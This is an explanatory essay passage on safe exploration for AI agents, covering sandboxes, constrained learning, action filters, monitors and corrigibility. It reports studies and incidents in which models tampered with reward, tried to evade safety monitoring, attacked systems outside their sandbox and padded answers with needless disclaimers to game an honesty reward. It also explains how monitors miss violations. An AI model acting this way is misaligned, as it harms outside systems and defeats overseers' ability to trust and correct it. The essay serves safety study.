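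To test how much the training tasks matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations where another language model invented the result of every command, the trained model was willing to attack systems outside its sandbox, tamper with its own reward and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several publicly available Claude models. This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can spread to more dangerous behaviour. It does not show that removing such tasks makes a model safe, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating caused all of its incidents.

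Finding the flawed tasks takes a lot of human work. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Automated tools did much of the searching, but human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

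How the developer frames the cheating may matter too. In work described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of cheating in programming tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat. A plausible explanation is that it learned to follow the request instead of learning that cheating is generally a good way to get a high score. Because this model copied demonstrations, the result may not apply to a model that discovers a new way to cheat by trial and error.

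None of these methods guarantees that the model will stay within a safety limit during training, because each penalty comes after a violation, and only if the grader recognises it. Models can also exploit rewards for good behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic found that a model in training was adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy.

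### Trying the four mechanisms on an agent

A constrained learning algorithm needs a measure of the harm from each attempt, and a sandbox can help provide one. If the sandbox blocks an attempt to reach a forbidden system, the algorithm can learn from the attempt and nobody outside is harmed. The designer can count every blocked attempt as harm that would have happened without the sandbox, as in the rule by Turchetta and colleagues for protections that end when training does. The Lagrangian method could then raise the penalty for blocked attempts until they became rare enough.

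The August posts from OpenAI and Anthropic describe penalties, but not a bound on expected cost. A bound would make the safety target explicit. It would still allow some violations, which may be acceptable for small breaches of instructions but not for attacks on other companies. The measured cost also includes only the violations that the monitor detects. If the model shifts to violations that the monitor misses, the measured cost can fall below the limit while the true cost stays above it.

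The problem for action filters is that nobody has a complete model of the environment. The shield for the water tank needed a list of every way the water level could respond to the valve. The effects of a command on a computer can depend on every program installed there, and on other computers if the machine is connected to them. An engineer can write a reliable filter for an agent whose only tool reads files in one folder, but not for an agent that can run any program.

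A learned filter such as Anthropic's classifier needs no such model, but it can miss dangers. Anthropic reports that, in tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviours seen in its incidents. Another type of monitor, which examines the agent's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because it took the agent's claim that everything was simulated as true. Filters should therefore also use evidence other than what the agent writes about itself.

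Checking commands one at a time is not enough either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) found that every step in a long attempt can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. The company therefore added a monitor that follows the entire attempt and can pause it. It resembles a safety critic, but nobody has proved that it will intervene before the last safe step.

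The widening safe set could reasonably start with a model that can only write text, or one in a sealed sandbox with a few harmless tools. Expanding the set from there is harder. SafeOpt could certify a slightly higher speed because the experimenter had specified a limit on how quickly the stopping margin could shrink, but commands have no comparable limit. A command that deletes one folder may differ by a single character from one that deletes a whole disk, so experience with the first is no evidence that the second is safe.

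Companies widen an agent's access in stages, from the sandbox to employees and then to the public. But people decide on each step after reviewing the evidence, and no slope limit connects one stage to the next. They can establish that the model behaved well with less access, which is useful but does not settle how it will behave with more.

Testing before adoption does not require continuity between commands, but ruling out rare harms requires a very large number of attempts. An experimenter needs about 30,000 independent attempts without serious harm to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes it in at most one attempt in 10,000. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 30,000 attempts take 300,000 hours, or 12.5 days with 1,000 agents working in parallel. A company might do this before a release but could not do it after every update during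 training.

Reusing old records would not help much, because importance sampling multiplies together one weight per decision. For a language model, every token is a decision. If the new model is just 1% more likely to choose each token in an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that attempt gets a weight of about 10⁴³, so one record would outweigh all the others.

The attempts also have to resemble real use. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal the risk of misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents, partly because they had not included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The September guidelines therefore recommend tracking how often this happens and setting thresholds that block further progress.

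Restoring an earlier copy of a model often doesn't undo the harm an agent has done. Anthropic could discard three days of training because it had saved an earlier copy of the model, and an experimenter can restore a sandbox in the same way. Neither step restores data that an agent has deleted from somebody else's computer or recalls information it has sent out. Trial and error is therefore fairly safe inside a sealed sandbox, and methods that learn from a limited number of accidents are reasonable there. The ramp problem returns once an action can have effects outside the sandbox, because the only way to find out what an unfamiliar command does may be to cause irreparable harm.

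### When the model decides what to explore

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic difficulty in *Safe Exploration and Corrigibility* (2019). Under the ε-greedy rule, exploration is separate from the policy. An engineer can check that the robot's preferred moves are safe, then work out what the random ones could do. In many newer algorithms, the learned policy also controls exploration, so the engineer cannot check exploration separately.

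Hubinger argues that learned exploration works better because exploring is useful only as a means to an end. A capable system tries an uncertain action when the information is worth more to it than what it gives up. But that value depends on the system's goal, so the system will look for better ways to reach the goal it has learned and has no reason to investigate whether people wanted it to have that goal.

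Hubinger gives the example of a model that learned to solve mazes with a green arrow at the exit. It may have learned to look for the arrow instead of the exit, and the two goals lead to the same behaviour until someone moves the arrow. Better exploration then makes the model quicker at finding the arrow, but does not lead it to try both the arrow and the exit to learn which one its designers meant. Hubinger calls this missing kind of search *objective exploration*, and regards most work on safe exploration as restraining the kind that improves the system's abilities.

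He connects this to *corrigibility*, a system's openness to correction. A system can be indifferent to people changing its goal, as Holtman's car-factory controller became when its reward made up for the change. A more helpful system would look for information that helps people correct it. The workshop robot would then stop at an unlabelled ramp and ask, even if it expected to deliver more parts by trying the ramp right away.

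Language-model agents fit Hubinger's premise well. The algorithm adds some randomness to the choice of tokens, but the model determines which file to open, which program to try and what to do when a method fails. Limiting that randomness would not change most of this exploration.

The incidents at Anthropic show how much these decisions can vary. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that they were a copy, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. When researchers restarted it from intermediate points, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5 continued even when researchers made it clearer that real systems were at risk, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Both models were still pursuing their assigned tasks, so the danger came from how much harm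 they would accept to finish them.

One objection to Hubinger's argument is that a sandbox without gaps works regardless of the model's goals. If the sandbox has gaps, however, the risk depends on whether the model looks for them. In simulation, the model from the 80 flawed environments repeatedly tried to get around its monitoring.

The designer can influence those aims through the learning process. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced the tendency to misread evidence in favour of continuing a task, on an evaluation kept out of training. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulated results apply to the real world. Even if they do apply, a finished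 model that takes such actions in 30% of runs still needs the sandbox, and a model still in training may do no better.
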